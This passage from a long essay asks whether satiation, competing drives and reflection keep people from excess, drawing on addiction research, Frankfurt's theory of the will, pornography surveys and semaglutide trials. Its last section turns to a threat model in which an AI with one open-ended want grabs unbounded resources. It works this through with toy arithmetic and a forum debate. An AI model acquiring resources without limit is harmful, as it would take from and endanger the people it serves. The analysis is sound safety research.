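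Lenoir and colleagues then tried to reverse the result. They raised the dose of cocaine sixfold, to half the amount that causes convulsions. They delayed the saccharin by up to 18 seconds, in case the rats chose it because it arrived sooner. They required eight lever presses for either reward instead of two. They also tested 11 rats that had been given cocaine for six hours a day for about three weeks and had more than tripled their intake, a standard sign of addiction in rats. Another ten rats had an hour of free access to cocaine immediately before choosing. In every case, the rats preferred saccharin.

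These rats wanted cocaine, since they preferred it to plain water. Rats with nothing else to choose take about 30 doses in the length of a session, but with saccharin available these rats took about three, including the compulsory samples. They took less cocaine because their drive for saccharin was stronger. Satiation can't explain the tenfold drop, because three doses are far fewer than a rat takes before it stops by itself.

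The rats didn't follow Gossen's rule exactly. If saccharin is better every time, and eight short drinks are too few to tire of it, a perfect maximizer should always choose it, but the rats chose cocaine on about 16 percent of trials. Lenoir and colleagues attribute this to the matching law, the tendency of animals and people to spread their choices in proportion to what each option is worth. When the cocaine lever delivered nothing, rats still chose it 8 percent of the time, so some of those choices were probably random.

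The reward that the rats preferred to cocaine was saccharin, and Lenoir and colleagues suggest that very sweet drinks are also supernormal stimuli. Rats preferred ordinary sugar to cocaine too, so saccharin's lack of calories wasn't what attracted them. The experiment therefore gives only some support to the idea that humans can moderate their desires. Competition between drives kept the rats from one superstimulus by drawing them to another, because the strongest drive wins whether or not it is good for the animal. Lenoir and colleagues speculate that the abundance of sugar in rich countries may similarly protect people from drug addiction, though with harms of its own.

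The choice also depends on how much work each reward requires. A rat that prefers saccharin when both require the same work may choose cocaine when saccharin requires more. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats*, a later study from the same laboratory, raised the work required for saccharin in steps, up to 16 times that for cocaine, to find the point at which rats would switch.

Monkeys have resisted cocaine less well than rats. Lenoir and colleagues cite earlier research in which most monkeys chose high doses of cocaine over dry food, even while losing a dangerous amount of weight. This may be partly because the food was barely sweet and, in some studies, took ten times as much effort to get as the drug. But in one study all the monkeys preferred the highest dose of cocaine to a sugar pellet that took the same effort to get. Lenoir and colleagues acknowledge that primates may be more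 susceptible to cocaine than rodents. If so, the rat results overstate how well people can resist cocaine.

### Company, alcohol and Rat Park

For people, the main rivals to a drug are more likely to be family, friends and work than sweet water. In *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models* (2018), Marco Venniro and colleagues let rats choose between a lever that delivered heroin or methamphetamine and one that opened a door to another rat. The US National Institute on Drug Abuse, where the team worked, reports in *Rats Prefer Social Interaction to Heroin or Methamphetamine* (2019) that the rats chose the door more than 90 percent of the time, even those that had taken methamphetamine for many days and behaved in ways that resemble human addiction.

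Company protected the rats less well when the experimenters delayed it or punished the rats for choosing it. *What does a dollar mean to you*, a paper on paying patients to stay off drugs, describes the same pattern in a later experiment with cocaine, where every rat always chose company unless it came late or with a punishment. People who use drugs heavily often face both conditions, because their families may be far away or angry with them, while the drug works within minutes.

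The result doesn't hold for every drug. *Wistar rats choose alcohol over social interaction in a discrete-choice model* (Augier, Schwabl and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar test with alcohol. In the first experiment, 28 of 32 rats preferred alcohol to time with a cagemate. To test whether rats that live in groups had already had enough company, the researchers kept some rats in isolation for weeks. The isolated rats pressed more than twice as often for company when it was the only reward available, which suggests they had missed it. But when they had to choose, they took alcohol about 96 percent of the time, like the rats that lived in groups. They became indifferent between the two only when alcohol required 14 times as many presses as company.

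In the same group's earlier work, only about 15 percent of rats chose alcohol over saccharin, so alcohol isn't irresistible to them, even though they prefer it to company. Venniro's team used a different strain of rat, which may explain some of the disagreement but can't fully explain so large a reversal.

Company can also increase drug use. *Is It Possible to Shift from Down to Top Rank*, a review of research on cocaine and social rank, reports that rats living in pairs take more cocaine if both have access to it and less if only one does. Economists would call company a complement to the drug in the first case and a substitute in the second. The same is true of people, for whom an evening with friends competes with drinking only if they meet somewhere other than a bar.

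The most famous experiment on rival rewards is Rat Park, which the Canadian psychologist Bruce Alexander and colleagues ran in the late 1970s. They moved rats from small cages into a large enclosure with food, space to play, and other rats of both sexes. *From concepts to treatment*, a published dialogue between a laboratory researcher and a clinician, recounts that these rats preferred plain water to water laced with morphine. Popular accounts often conclude that the cage causes addiction and the drug hardly matters.

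The experiment can't support so strong a conclusion, because moving to the park changed the rats' space, company, exercise, sex lives and probably their stress all at once. Caged rats may have drunk morphine to relieve the misery of isolation, in which case the park made the drug less valuable to them rather than offering something better. Attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. Bruce Petrie (1996) tried twice and did not find the original difference, possibly because the supplier's rats had changed genetically in the meantime. *From concepts to treatment* acknowledges that the original had biases, but points to many later, better controlled studies in which rats took less of a drug when they had another reward. Those studies are better evidence, though Augier and colleagues' results show that there are exceptions.

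### Money instead of methamphetamine

Carl Hart, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, has run similar experiments with people. *Comparison of intranasal methamphetamine and d-amphetamine self-administration by humans* (Kirkpatrick, Gunderson and colleagues, 2012) reports one with 13 men who used methamphetamine on about nine days a month. On the first day of each two-day block, each man snorted a dose of methamphetamine, d-amphetamine or a placebo, and received either $5 (seven of the men) or $20 (the other six). The next day he chose ten times between a tenth of that dose and a tenth of that money.

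The men chose the drug 41 percent of the time when the alternative was $5 and 17 percent of the time when it was $20. These averages include the placebo sessions, so they understate the appeal of a strong dose. The men chose the large doses significantly more often than placebo when the alternative was $5, but the size of the dose made no significant difference when it was $20.

Participants had to press a mouse button to earn each tenth of a reward, and the number of presses rose each time they picked the same reward, from 50 for the first tenth to 2,800 for the last. This encouraged them to mix the two. Five tenths of each would have taken 3,100 presses, while eight tenths of the money and two of the drug would have taken 6,500. The men in the $20 group came close to the second split, so they did about twice the work of an even split to get more money and less methamphetamine.

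Money is an imperfect alternative, though, because people can spend it on drugs later. *Alternative reinforcers differentially modify cocaine self-administration by humans* (Hart, 2000) compared $5 in cash with a merchandise voucher as alternatives to cocaine for six experienced cocaine smokers, and found that the two affected cocaine use to different degrees. Effort also matters. In *Alternative reinforcer response cost impacts cocaine choice in humans* (2012), volunteers chose cocaine less often when the alternative took less work to earn than the drug did.

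These studies are small, and only three of Kirkpatrick and colleagues' 13 participants were dependent on methamphetamine. None was looking for treatment, and all had passed medical and psychiatric examinations. They also chose in a laboratory, when they could expect to use the drug again soon. The results show that regular users of a powerful stimulant will give it up for an afternoon in exchange for $20, but they are much weaker evidence about people who have already lost their jobs and families because of their drug use.

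### How many people drugs capture

Surveys can show how often competing drives fail outside the laboratory. In *Comparative Epidemiology of Dependence on Tobacco, Alcohol, Controlled Substances, and Inhalants*, Anthony, Warner and Kessler (1994) calculated what share of Americans aged 15 to 54 who had ever used a drug had become dependent on it. In *Probability and predictors of transition from first use to dependence*, Lopez-Quintero and colleagues (2011) used a later national survey to estimate a user's lifetime chance of becoming dependent.

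| Drug | Users already dependent at some time (Anthony and colleagues) | Estimated lifetime chance (Lopez-Quintero and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco or nicotine | 32% | 68% |
| Heroin | 23% | not estimated |
| Cocaine | 17% | 21% |
| Alcohol | 15% | 23% |
| Cannabis | 9% | 9% |

The lifetime estimates are higher partly because they include people who had not yet become dependent when they were interviewed. This matters most for nicotine, since dependence on it can appear decades after the first cigarette.

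Except for nicotine, these figures fit premise 1 of the objection, that most people stop well short of the limit. About four in five people who try cocaine never become dependent on it. Nicotine is a serious exception, and competition between drives may help explain why. A cigarette gives a far less intense high than cocaine, but it hardly interferes with anything else. People could traditionally smoke while working, talking to friends or finishing a meal, so their other wants gave them little reason to stop. The pharmacology of nicotine withdrawal surely matters too, but the strength of a pleasure seems to be a poor guide to how many people will become dependent on it.

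The latest figures for current use look worse. SAMHSA (2026), the US agency for substance abuse and mental health, surveyed more than 60,000 people aged 12 or older in 2025. It estimates that 26.0 million people in the US had a drug use disorder in the past year, meaning that repeated use had damaged their health or kept them from meeting their responsibilities. According to SAMHSA's *2025 Companion Infographic Report* (2026), 69.8 million had used an illicit drug in the past year, mostly marijuana. That is more than one person with a disorder for every three users. The ratio is lower worldwide. At the launch of its 2026 World Drug Report, the United Nations (2026) estimated that 331 million people used drugs in 2024 and that 63 million had a drug use disorder, or about one for every five users.

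These ratios are consistent with the earlier studies. Someone who tried cocaine twice in college and never again counts as a user in Anthony and colleagues' calculation but not in SAMHSA's. Current users are the people who didn't stop, so a larger share of them have a disorder. The US criteria also include mild disorders that would not have counted as dependence in 1994. On the other hand, SAMHSA leaves out people in jail and homeless people outside shelters, who are probably more likely than average to be addicted.

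Alcohol is the fairest test of premise 1 because it is legal, cheap and available almost everywhere in the United States. In 2025, 44.4 percent of people aged 12 or older had drunk alcohol in the past month, and 5.0 percent were heavy drinkers, who had binged on at least five days that month. Most people can live with easy access to alcohol without trouble, but 8.9 percent, or 25.7 million people, had an alcohol use disorder in the past year.

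### When prices and rivals change

Drug laws make the low rates of capture harder to interpret. Only 0.9 percent of Americans used methamphetamine in 2025, but it is illegal, dangerous to buy and ruinous to a person's reputation. In Gossen's terms, these deterrents raise its price. The low figure was measured with them in place, so it doesn't show what people do when deterrents are weak, which is what premise 1 concerns.

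In the North American opioid crisis, jobs and families did not protect many people from addiction once they could get opioids easily and cheaply from a doctor. According to the UN's presenter, the crisis began when companies marketed pharmaceutical opioids aggressively and doctors overprescribed them. It has since killed just under a million people, though deaths are an imperfect measure of capture because fentanyl is so potent that even an occasional user can die of it.

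Cocaine is also getting easier to find. The UN estimates that manufacturers produced nearly five times as much in 2024 as a decade earlier, and *List of findings*, from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), reports strong growth in both demand and supply. UNODC also reports that the share of people using any drug rose by 20 percent between 2014 and 2024. Increased supply may have caused some of this growth, but rising demand also leads to more supply, so we can't tell from these figures alone how much.

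Making a drug scarcer doesn't necessarily send its users back to wholesome activities. After the Afghan government banned opium production, the country's output fell by 95 percent in 2023. The UN expects existing stocks to run out around the end of 2026 and worries mainly that users will switch to synthetic opioids, some more potent than fentanyl. In the United States, cigarette smoking fell from 16.0 percent of people in 2021 to 12.4 percent in 2025, but nicotine vaping rose from 8.3 percent in 2022 to 10.1 percent. Some smokers probably switched to vaping as a more convenient source of nicotine.

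Cannabis use among teenagers has fallen in several rich countries. The UN's presenter said this may be because teenagers increasingly believe that cannabis is harmful, because other drugs compete with it, or because teenagers spend more time on social media and games and less time together in the evening. If the last explanation is right, one superstimulus has displaced another, as saccharin displaced cocaine in Lenoir and colleagues' rats.

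Competing drives do restrain people, but how much depends a lot on circumstances. This is a problem for premise 4 of the objection, which requires competing drives to keep an AI within bounds too. People mostly can't change the drawbacks of what they want. Someone who wants heroin can't make it legal, remove the risk of overdose or get back the hours they lose to it. A very capable agent could work on reducing the drawbacks of whatever it wanted, and the example of the man and his friends shows how much that can matter. It would also have far more resources to divide among its drives, which raises separate difficulties.

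### Disordered choice or brain disease

Researchers disagree about what goes wrong in people who become addicted to drugs. According to the brain disease model, repeated drug use changes the brain in ways that weaken a person's control over their use. Others argue that addiction is a disorder of choice, in which people still respond to consequences and alternatives but choose badly, perhaps because they give too much weight to immediate effects. The disagreement bears on whether other drives can still compete with the desire for the drug in an addicted person.

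Several of the experiments favor the view that it is. Rats that had tripled their cocaine intake still switched to saccharin, and heavy methamphetine use did not stop rats from choosing company. *From concepts to treatment* argues that no animal study has convincingly shown a complete loss of control over drug use. An animal alone in a cage with a drug has nothing else to do, so its drug taking may reflect a lack of choice more than compulsion. Many people also recover. SAMHSA found that 30.6 million American adults believed they had had a problem with drugs or alcohol at some point, and 73 percent of them considered themselves recovered or in recovery. However, the survey let respondents define "recovery" themselves and could not include anyone who had died.

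There is also good evidence that drugs leave lasting changes. In Venniro and colleagues' experiment, some rats stopped taking methamphetamine because the experimenters took it away. In half-hour tests of craving, the males in this group pressed the drug lever about 15 times on the first day of abstinence and about 32 times on day 45. Among males that had given up the drug for company, the number rose from about 20 to about 25, which was not a significant increase. Brain activity in regions associated with craving was also lower in the rats that had chosen company. A drug can evidently change the brain so that craving grows, and a good alternative can largely prevent this growth.

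Neither view fully supports the claim that humans moderate their pursuit of superstimuli. If addicted people are still choosing, then competing drives work in everyone, but moderation depends as much on people's options as on their minds. A strong enough superstimulus can destroy the restraint that should limit its use if addiction damages the ability to choose. Both views also leave out that many addicted people report taking the drug while wishing they did not want it.

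## Reflective endorsement, tested on pornography and appetite drugs

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt built a theory of the will around addicts like these. In his 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, he argued that people differ from other animals because they have desires about their own desires. A person who wants food, for example, can also wish the craving would stop and feel defeated when it doesn't.

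### Frankfurt's addicts

A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as eat a slice of cheesecake. A second-order desire is a desire about another desire, such as the wish to feel like exercising. People usually have several first-order desires at a time and don't act on many of them. Frankfurt calls the desire that leads a person to act the person's "will".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Frankfurt's example of a therapist who would like to feel a craving for narcotics in order to understand a patient better, but has no wish to act on it. By contrast, a dieter who repeatedly gives in to sugar cravings wants her desire for health to determine what she eats. Frankfurt calls a wish like the dieter's a second-order volition.

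Frankfurt then imagines three addicts with the same craving. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to abstain. He has a second-order volition that the desire to abstain should win, but the craving wins. The willing addict is glad to be addicted. If his craving stopped moving him, he would do whatever was necessary to get it back, according to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*. The third addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, feels the same conflict as the unwilling addict but doesn't care which desire wins. Frankfurt thought that all nonhuman animals and very young children were wantons. A six-year-old who hates broccoli may well answer that it is disgusting if you ask whether he would like to like it.

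All three addicts take the drug. Which one a person resembles matters a lot for explaining free will and moral responsibility, as Frankfurt wanted to do, but much less for measuring how much of the drug people take. The objection from human moderation also requires that people who think about their desires tend to disapprove of the excessive ones, unlike the willing addict, and that their disapproval has some power over what they do, unlike the unwilling addict's.

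Frankfurt was unclear about the second of these. Rostbøll (2004), in *Freedom as Satisfaction?*, finds two different ideas of freedom in the 1971 essay. On one, a person is free only if they could have made a different desire effective. On the other, they need only act on the desire they want to act on, even if nothing they thought could have changed it. Rostbøll argues that Frankfurt later drifted toward the weaker idea. Only the stronger one describes a restraint. If a man's appetites happen to match his ideals, we can't learn from him whether those ideals would restrain him if his appetites changed.

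Another puzzle is why second-order desires should have any special authority. The philosopher Gary Watson asked whether someone couldn't be a wanton about those too, wishing to be thin, for example, without ever asking whether they approve of that wish. Adding third-order and fourth-order desires only moves the problem up a level. Frankfurt first replied that a person can settle the matter with a decisive commitment, much as someone who has checked a sum may reasonably stop checking. He later said that a person need only be satisfied with the desire, meaning they have no interest in changing it. Rostbøll points out that this makes a free person sound rather like a wanton.

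A harder case for Frankfurt is an addict who endorses his addiction only because the drug has damaged his judgment. His desires fit together, so he passes Frankfurt's test, but for the wrong reason. This is also a practical worry about superstimuli, because people often form their opinion of a product while using it every day.

Watson's own answer was that people govern themselves when they act on their values, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* explains. On his view, the dieter's wish has authority because she thinks health is worth having, not because it is a desire about another desire. That seems closer to what defenders of human moderation have in mind, but it also means that a person's restraint can only be as good as her values.

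### Holding back for other reasons

A hypothetical safe pill that permanently removes a desire can separate people who object to the desire from people who merely have a reason not to satisfy it today. The father who stopped at two beers so that he could drive would refuse the pill, but the unwilling addict would take it at once. The test isn't perfect, because a person might refuse the pill out of fear of pills.

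Willpower is different from reflective endorsement. It is the effort of not doing what one feels like doing, and people can use it for almost any purpose. A burglar hiding in a wardrobe uses willpower to hold in a sneeze. Somebody who has decided to give up smoking may need little of it if they keep no cigarettes in the house and avoid friends who smoke. A stronger competing urge can also stop a person without any reflection. A seasick smoker, for example, doesn't want a cigarette, whatever he thinks about smoking.

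Experience can also change the taste itself. Suppose a child who thinks unlimited candy would be wonderful eats a whole bagful and feels dreadful. A month later she doesn't much want candy. On one account, she wanted something good to eat, wrongly believed that a bagful of candy was it, and has now corrected her mistake. On the other, she made no mistake, because she really did like the prospect of all that candy, and the sickness then changed what her brain treats as desirable.

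These accounts are partly compatible, because the second describes a mechanism and the first evaluates its result. But they have different implications for candy that doesn't make anyone sick. If the child's original desire was sound and only the sickness was bad, a manufacturer who sells her harmless candy has solved her problem. If she was wrong about what was worth wanting, the harmless candy only removes the experience that would have taught her so. Sucralose is a partial version of that candy. I think the first account overstates what a child can learn from a stomach ache. She learns that a bagful of candy makes her ill, but nothing about what is worth wanting.

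This kind of learning depends on quick and unmistakable consequences. A child who overeats candy feels ill within the hour. A smoker may not fall ill for thirty years, and an opioid user may learn that the drug feels wonderful and become dependent before learning the harm it does. People can't easily make up for this delay through foresight, either. *Preference Discovery*, a paper by economists, cites psychological research showing that people predict their enjoyment fairly well when an experience is familiar and immediate, but fail to predict changes in their own tastes. Reflection is most useful when people would learn too late from their own experience, because they can act on other people's experience first.

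### How often people resist

*Everyday Temptations* (Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues, 2012) measured how often people struggle with their desires. For a week, 205 adults in and around Würzburg, Germany, carried smartphones that signaled seven times a day. Each time, participants reported any desire they had felt in the past half hour, how strong it was, whether it conflicted with another goal, whether they had tried to resist it and whether they had acted on it. They reported 7,827 desires, most often for food, sleep and drink.

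About 47 percent of the desires conflicted at least mildly with some other goal, and participants tried to resist 42 percent. They acted on 70 percent of the desires they didn't resist and 17 percent of those they did. Even when they tried to resist a desire they had rated "irresistible", they gave in only about a quarter of the time. Participants were no more likely to resist strong desires than weak ones, so they weren't simply choosing to resist the easy ones.

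These numbers suggest that people are very good at restraining themselves, but they measure more than reflective endorsement. Hofmann, Vohs and Baumeister (2012), in *What People Desire, Feel Conflicted About, and Try to Resist*, sorted the 7,573 goals that participants said their desires had interfered with. Using time well and achieving something at work, in study or in sport made up 57 percent of these goals, and health another 23 percent. Ending a dependence and moral integrity together made up less than 4 percent. The most conflicted desires were for leisure and sleep. A student who wants a nap during a lecture doesn't object to wanting naps, and would refuse the pill. Most of the conflicts therefore look like competing drives, although some of the conflicts with health goals surely involved disapproval of the desire itself.

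Success also varied with the temptation. Participants resisted sexual urges relatively well, but when they tried to resist using media, such as checking email or social networks, they gave in 42 percent of the time. The study predates endless feeds of short videos, so the figure may well be higher now. Cravings for tobacco and alcohol were, on average, the weakest of any category, even though both are addictive.

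Participants resisted 38 percent of their desires when nobody nearby was indulging in the same thing, and 28 percent when somebody was. Trying to resist normally cut the chance of giving in by about 50 percentage points, but by only 11 among very drunk participants. Alcohol, itself a superstimulus, can thus weaken restraint toward other superstimuli.

People who scored high on a self-control questionnaire had weaker desires, fewer conflicts and less need to resist, but they were no better at resisting. *Beyond Resistance* (Wenzel et al., 2026) also describes research in which such people report fewer conflicts without necessarily resisting better in the moment. Perhaps they arrange their lives to avoid temptation. If so, much of the effect of reflection comes before the temptation, such as when someone decides not to buy biscuits, and a study of people resisting biscuits would miss it.

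The sample was young, and nearly three-quarters were students. Participants decided for themselves what counted as resisting, and some who gave in may not have wanted to say that they had tried, so the 17 percent is probably an underestimate.

### Disapproving of pornography and watching it

Pornography is about as freely available as any superstimulus. It costs nothing, never runs out, and can be viewed in private without going through a dealer. If only price and scarcity kept people from excess, we would expect most users to be in serious trouble.

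Most of the 82,243 adults surveyed in 42 countries for *Problematic pornography use across countries, genders, and sexual orientations* (Bőthe and colleagues, 2024) were not at risk of problematic use. The questionnaires asked about signs such as failed attempts to cut down, needing more to get the same effect, and conflict with the rest of life. The main questionnaire put 3.2 percent of participants at risk. Others put the share as high as 16.6 percent, so the estimate depends heavily on how researchers define problematic use. The participants volunteered for an online survey about sex and may not represent the general population.

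Even the higher figure is consistent with premise 1 of the objection, but we can infer little from it about why people stop. Orgasm produces satiation for at least a while, and pornography competes with sleep, work and sex with other people. Many moderate users have probably never considered whether they approve of their desire for pornography.

The users who do disapprove are more informative. Psychologists use the term moral incongruence for doing something one believes is wrong. In their research review *Pornography Problems Due to Moral Incongruence*, Grubbs, Perry and colleagues (2019) found that moral incongruence was a much better predictor than the amount people watched of whether they believed they had a problem with pornography. A man who watches twice a month and thinks it is a sin may call himself an addict, while another who watches every day and sees nothing wrong with it may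 not.

Joshua Grubbs, Shane Kraus and Samuel Perry (2019) surveyed a nationally representative sample of Americans for *Self-reported addiction to pornography*. Eleven percent of men and 3 percent of women agreed at least somewhat that they were addicted. People who used pornography more often tended to feel more addicted, but so did people who were more religious or who disapproved of it more strongly on moral grounds. Under the World Health Organization's manual of diseases, distress that comes entirely from moral disapproval isn't sufficient for a diagnosis of compulsive sexual behavior disorder.

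So a person can lose control without disapproving, like Frankfurt's willing addict, or disapprove of pornography without losing control, watching very little of it. In the second case, it is hard to say whether reflection has failed. Perhaps he would watch every day if he didn't think it wrong. His disapproval would then have restrained him a great deal, but he gives it no credit because he compares himself with someone who watches none.

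Surveys of users can't settle this, because they leave out people whose disapproval keeps them from ever watching. Religious Americans watch less pornography on average than other Americans, which suggests that disapproval restrains some of them, though religious people also differ in many other ways. But many users think they are doing wrong, so sincere disapproval often fails to stop people from watching. Bőthe and colleagues found that only 4 to 10 percent of people with problematic use had ever sought treatment, while another 21 to 37 percent had wanted to but hadn't. Some of these people are presumably Frankfurt's unwilling addicts, who lack an effective way to act on their judgment.

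### A pill for wanting less

Something like the imaginary pill now exists for appetite. GLP-1 drugs imitate a hormone the gut releases after a meal. They make the stomach empty more slowly and act on the brain to reduce hunger, and many patients say they no longer think about food all day. The best known is semaglutide, which Novo Nordisk sells as Ozempic and Wegovy.

In *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults with Overweight or Obesity*, Wilding and colleagues (2021) gave 1,961 adults weekly injections of either semaglutide or a placebo for 68 weeks, along with counseling on diet and exercise. The semaglutide group lost 14.9 percent of their body weight on average, and the placebo group lost 2.4 percent. Both groups had volunteered to lose weight and had expert advice, so their reflective preferences were presumably much the same, but the placebo group had to act on those preferences with their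 appetites intact.

Many people have chosen to weaken their appetites this way. In a November 2025 poll by KFF, a health research organization, 18 percent of American adults said they had ever taken a GLP-1 drug and 12 percent were taking one. Some took it for diabetes and may have regarded the loss of appetite as a side effect. Gallup (2025) asked specifically about injections for weight loss and found that use rose from 5.8 percent of adults in early 2024 to 12.4 percent in 2025. Its estimate of adult obesity, based on self-reported height and weight, fell from 39.9 percent in 2022 to 37.0 percent. The drugs may not be the whole reason for the fall, but obesity had risen for decades before it, even though people disapproved of their own eating just as much then.

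Here people use reflection to decide on an injection, which strengthens satiation, and satiation then restrains their appetite. The three restraints are therefore less separate than the objection suggests. Reflection can also accomplish more this way, because a person has to make the decision only once a week, at a time they choose, rather than every time they pass the fridge.

Many people stop taking the drugs, however. Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Discontinuation and Reinitiation of Dual-Labeled GLP-1 Receptor Agonists*, followed 125,474 American patients with overweight or obesity. Within a year, 46.5 percent of those with type 2 diabetes and 64.8 percent of those without it had stopped. This is weak evidence that they preferred their old appetites, because the drugs are expensive and often cause nausea, and more than a third of those without diabetes who stopped were taking one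 again within a year. Appetite also returns when the drug leaves the body, whether or not the person wants it to. Wilding and colleagues (2022) followed participants from their trial for a year after the injections ended and found that they had regained about two-thirds of the weight they had lost.

Semaglutide may weaken other desires too. In *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, Hendershot and colleagues (2025) gave 48 adults either low-dose semaglutide or a placebo for nine weeks. Those on semaglutide drank less in a laboratory session at the end. In daily life, they had weaker cravings and consumed fewer drinks on the days they drank, but they drank on about as many days as the placebo group.

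None of the participants was seeking treatment for drinking. The drug apparently reduced a craving they hadn't set out to lose, so the trial is poor evidence about reflection, though it is good evidence about the drug. A technology for changing desires works the same way whatever its user thinks of the desire. An unwilling addict would use it to get rid of his craving, while a willing addict would look for one that kept his craving strong. Semaglutide sells well because many people already wanted to be thinner and healthier.

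### Refusing the experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick described the limiting case of a superstimulus in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. Someone floating in a tank with electrodes in their brain would believe they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do things, not just experience doing them, and to be a certain kind of person.

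An online essay, *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, describes a cruder version of the offer, in which the machine gives maximal pleasure for an abnormally long life and the scientists launch it into deep space so that nobody can interfere. According to the essay, most people still say no. It cites neuroscience to show that their refusal isn't just confusion. Wanting and liking depend on overlapping but separate systems in the brain. Mice with raised levels of dopamine, a chemical messenger, work harder for sweet food but show no more signs of enjoying it. If people can want what they don't enjoy, they can presumably also want things other than enjoyment.

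One reader of the essay replied that what people say they would do is almost worthless as evidence. The reader cited the hypnotic pull of World of Warcraft and predicted that the streets would be deserted if the machine existed and were easy to get. That prediction is too confident, but Hofmann's study gives a reason not to dismiss it. When participants tried to resist a desire, they gave in to media use more often than to almost anything else.

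Answers also change with the wording. Felipe De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, told students to imagine that they had been living in the machine all along and could now leave. 46 percent chose to stay when told only that their real lives were quite different, 87 percent when told that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, and half when told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. If people cared above all about being in touch with reality, nearly everyone should have left in every version. De Brigard suggests that many people prefer the life they are used to.

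In *Nozick's experience machine*, Hindriks and Douven (2018) changed the device instead. Roughly 70 percent of their participants refused the machine, but fewer than half refused a pill with similar effects on their experience. People may have a good reason to prefer the pill, since it leaves them able to move around in the world, or they may just find tanks and electrodes repellent. Either way, people who refuse Nozick's machine might still accept whatever a company eventually sells.

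The surveys give mild support to the objection from human moderation. Many people, when asked to think about unlimited pleasure, object to it because they value friends, achievements and the truth. But they already had those values before they were asked. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, traces many such values to a drive for the approval of people one admires, though other explanations are possible. A person who cared only about pleasure would still choose unlimited pleasure, however long he reflected.

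## Whether many limited drives make a limited agent

According to premise 4 of the objection, an AI whose wants satiate and compete with one another, much as people's do, would act within bounds that people can live with. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree, even for an AI with a great many wants, most of them easy to satisfy.

### One open-ended want among many

They replied, using the diver as an illustration, that one want that can never be fully satisfied makes the whole set insatiable. *If Anyone Builds It* applies this to an AI that can mostly get what it wants with the energy from a single nuclear power plant. If even one of its wants could be satisfied further, they argue, the AI will prefer to use the rest of the universe for that.

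Complexity is awkward for defenders of moderation because drives can only compete if an AI has several of them, and each extra drive is another chance for one to be open-ended. If each drive independently had a 5 percent chance of being open-ended, an AI with 50 drives would have a 92 percent chance of having at least one that was. Nobody knows the real figures, and drives produced by the same training process probably aren't independent, but adding drives can raise the chance and can't lower it.

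Yudkowsky and Soares add that a want with an obvious end point can also absorb unlimited resources. An AI that wants only to paint a particular car red may still be very slightly unsure, after painting it, that the car is red, and it could use more resources to check. It may also want the car to stay red, so it could build defenses against anyone who might paint it blue, including aliens who arrive millions of years from now.

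Today's AI systems may not work like this. In February 2026, a post on the forum LessWrong titled *What concrete mechanisms could lead to AI models having open-ended goals?* argued that doubt about having succeeded isn't one of those mechanisms, because models finish a task adequately and stop without trying to become ever more certain. One reader replied that models stop mainly because they lose track of long tasks, and that a more capable system with the same values would maximize.

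Another reader thought that a capable mind would almost always find something it preferred to what would happen anyway. For example, a person who learned that our world was a computer simulation would start to care about the computer, even though evolution never prepared anyone for that. This is a good argument that wants can extend far beyond the setting that shaped them, but it doesn't show that they become unlimited, since the person might be content once the computer was safe.

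### How much the open-ended want takes

Some arithmetic helps to show when an insatiable set of wants leads to insatiable behavior. Suppose an AI divides its resources between two wants, spending x units on the first and y units on the second, and that the total value to it is

V = 1 − exp(−x) + 0.01 ln(1 + y)

The first want is strong but levels off and never contributes more than 1. The second starts a hundred times weaker and grows more and more slowly, but it has no upper limit.

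By Gossen's rule, the AI should spend each unit where it adds the most value. An extra unit adds value at the rate exp(−x) when spent on x and 0.01/(1 + y) when spent on y. The AI therefore spends nothing on the second want until exp(−x) has fallen to 0.01, which takes about 4.6 units. After that, it keeps the two rates equal.

| Budget | Spent on the first want | Spent on the second want | Second want's share |
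|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 6.2 | 3.8 | 38% |
| 100 | 9.1 | 90.9 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 11.5 | 988.5 | 99% |

If this AI had a budget of 1, an observer would see no sign of its second want. With a budget of 1,000, the AI would appear to care about little else, although its preferences hadn't changed. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument seems right about agents like this one, which have large budgets and nothing to do with them except satisfy their wants.

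However, people usually leave some of their options unused because using them has drawbacks. Suppose the AI can take as many units as it likes, but each one has drawbacks worth c on the same scale as V, such as effort, danger or damage to something else the AI cares about. The AI should stop when another unit would add less than c, which happens at x = ln(1/c) and y = 0.01/c − 1.

The answer is very different if the second want also has a ceiling. If its value is 0.01(1 − exp(−y)) instead, it never contributes more than 0.01, and the AI stops at y = ln(0.01/c).

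| Cost per unit | Total taken if the second want has no ceiling | Total taken if it has a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 0.001 | 16 | 9 |
| 0.000001 | about 10,000 | 23 |
| 0.000000001 | about 10 million | 37 |

Each time the cost falls a thousandfold, the AI takes about a thousand times as much for the want without a ceiling. If both wants have ceilings, it takes only 14 more units in total.

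Both versions of the second want are insatiable because another unit always adds something. If an AI gave up nothing to get more, either version would lead it to take everything. So Yudkowsky and Soares are right that one insatiable want makes the whole set insatiable, but we can infer little from this about how much an AI would take if it had to give up something for each unit. That depends on whether one of its wants has no ceiling and on how little it eventually has to give up for each unit.

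The semi-outsider reviewer's examples of human restraint, such as not spraying the mosquitoes for fear of killing fireflies, are mostly about the drawbacks of acting. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, another page on the companion site, Yudkowsky and Soares ask people who say they have no large ambitions to imagine finding a genie. The genie reliably gives them what they really want and lists the side effects of each wish, starting with those they would mind most. Yudkowsky and Soares then ask whether anyone could persuade them to wipe out malaria.

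Most people could probably be persuaded to do it. The genie removes nearly all the drawbacks, and could presumably also get rid of the reviewer's mosquitoes without harming the fireflies. So some human moderation comes from the difficulty of getting things done, which a very capable AI would face much less. But a person who wants one enormous change, such as ending malaria, may be quite happy to stop there, without wanting every remaining atom.

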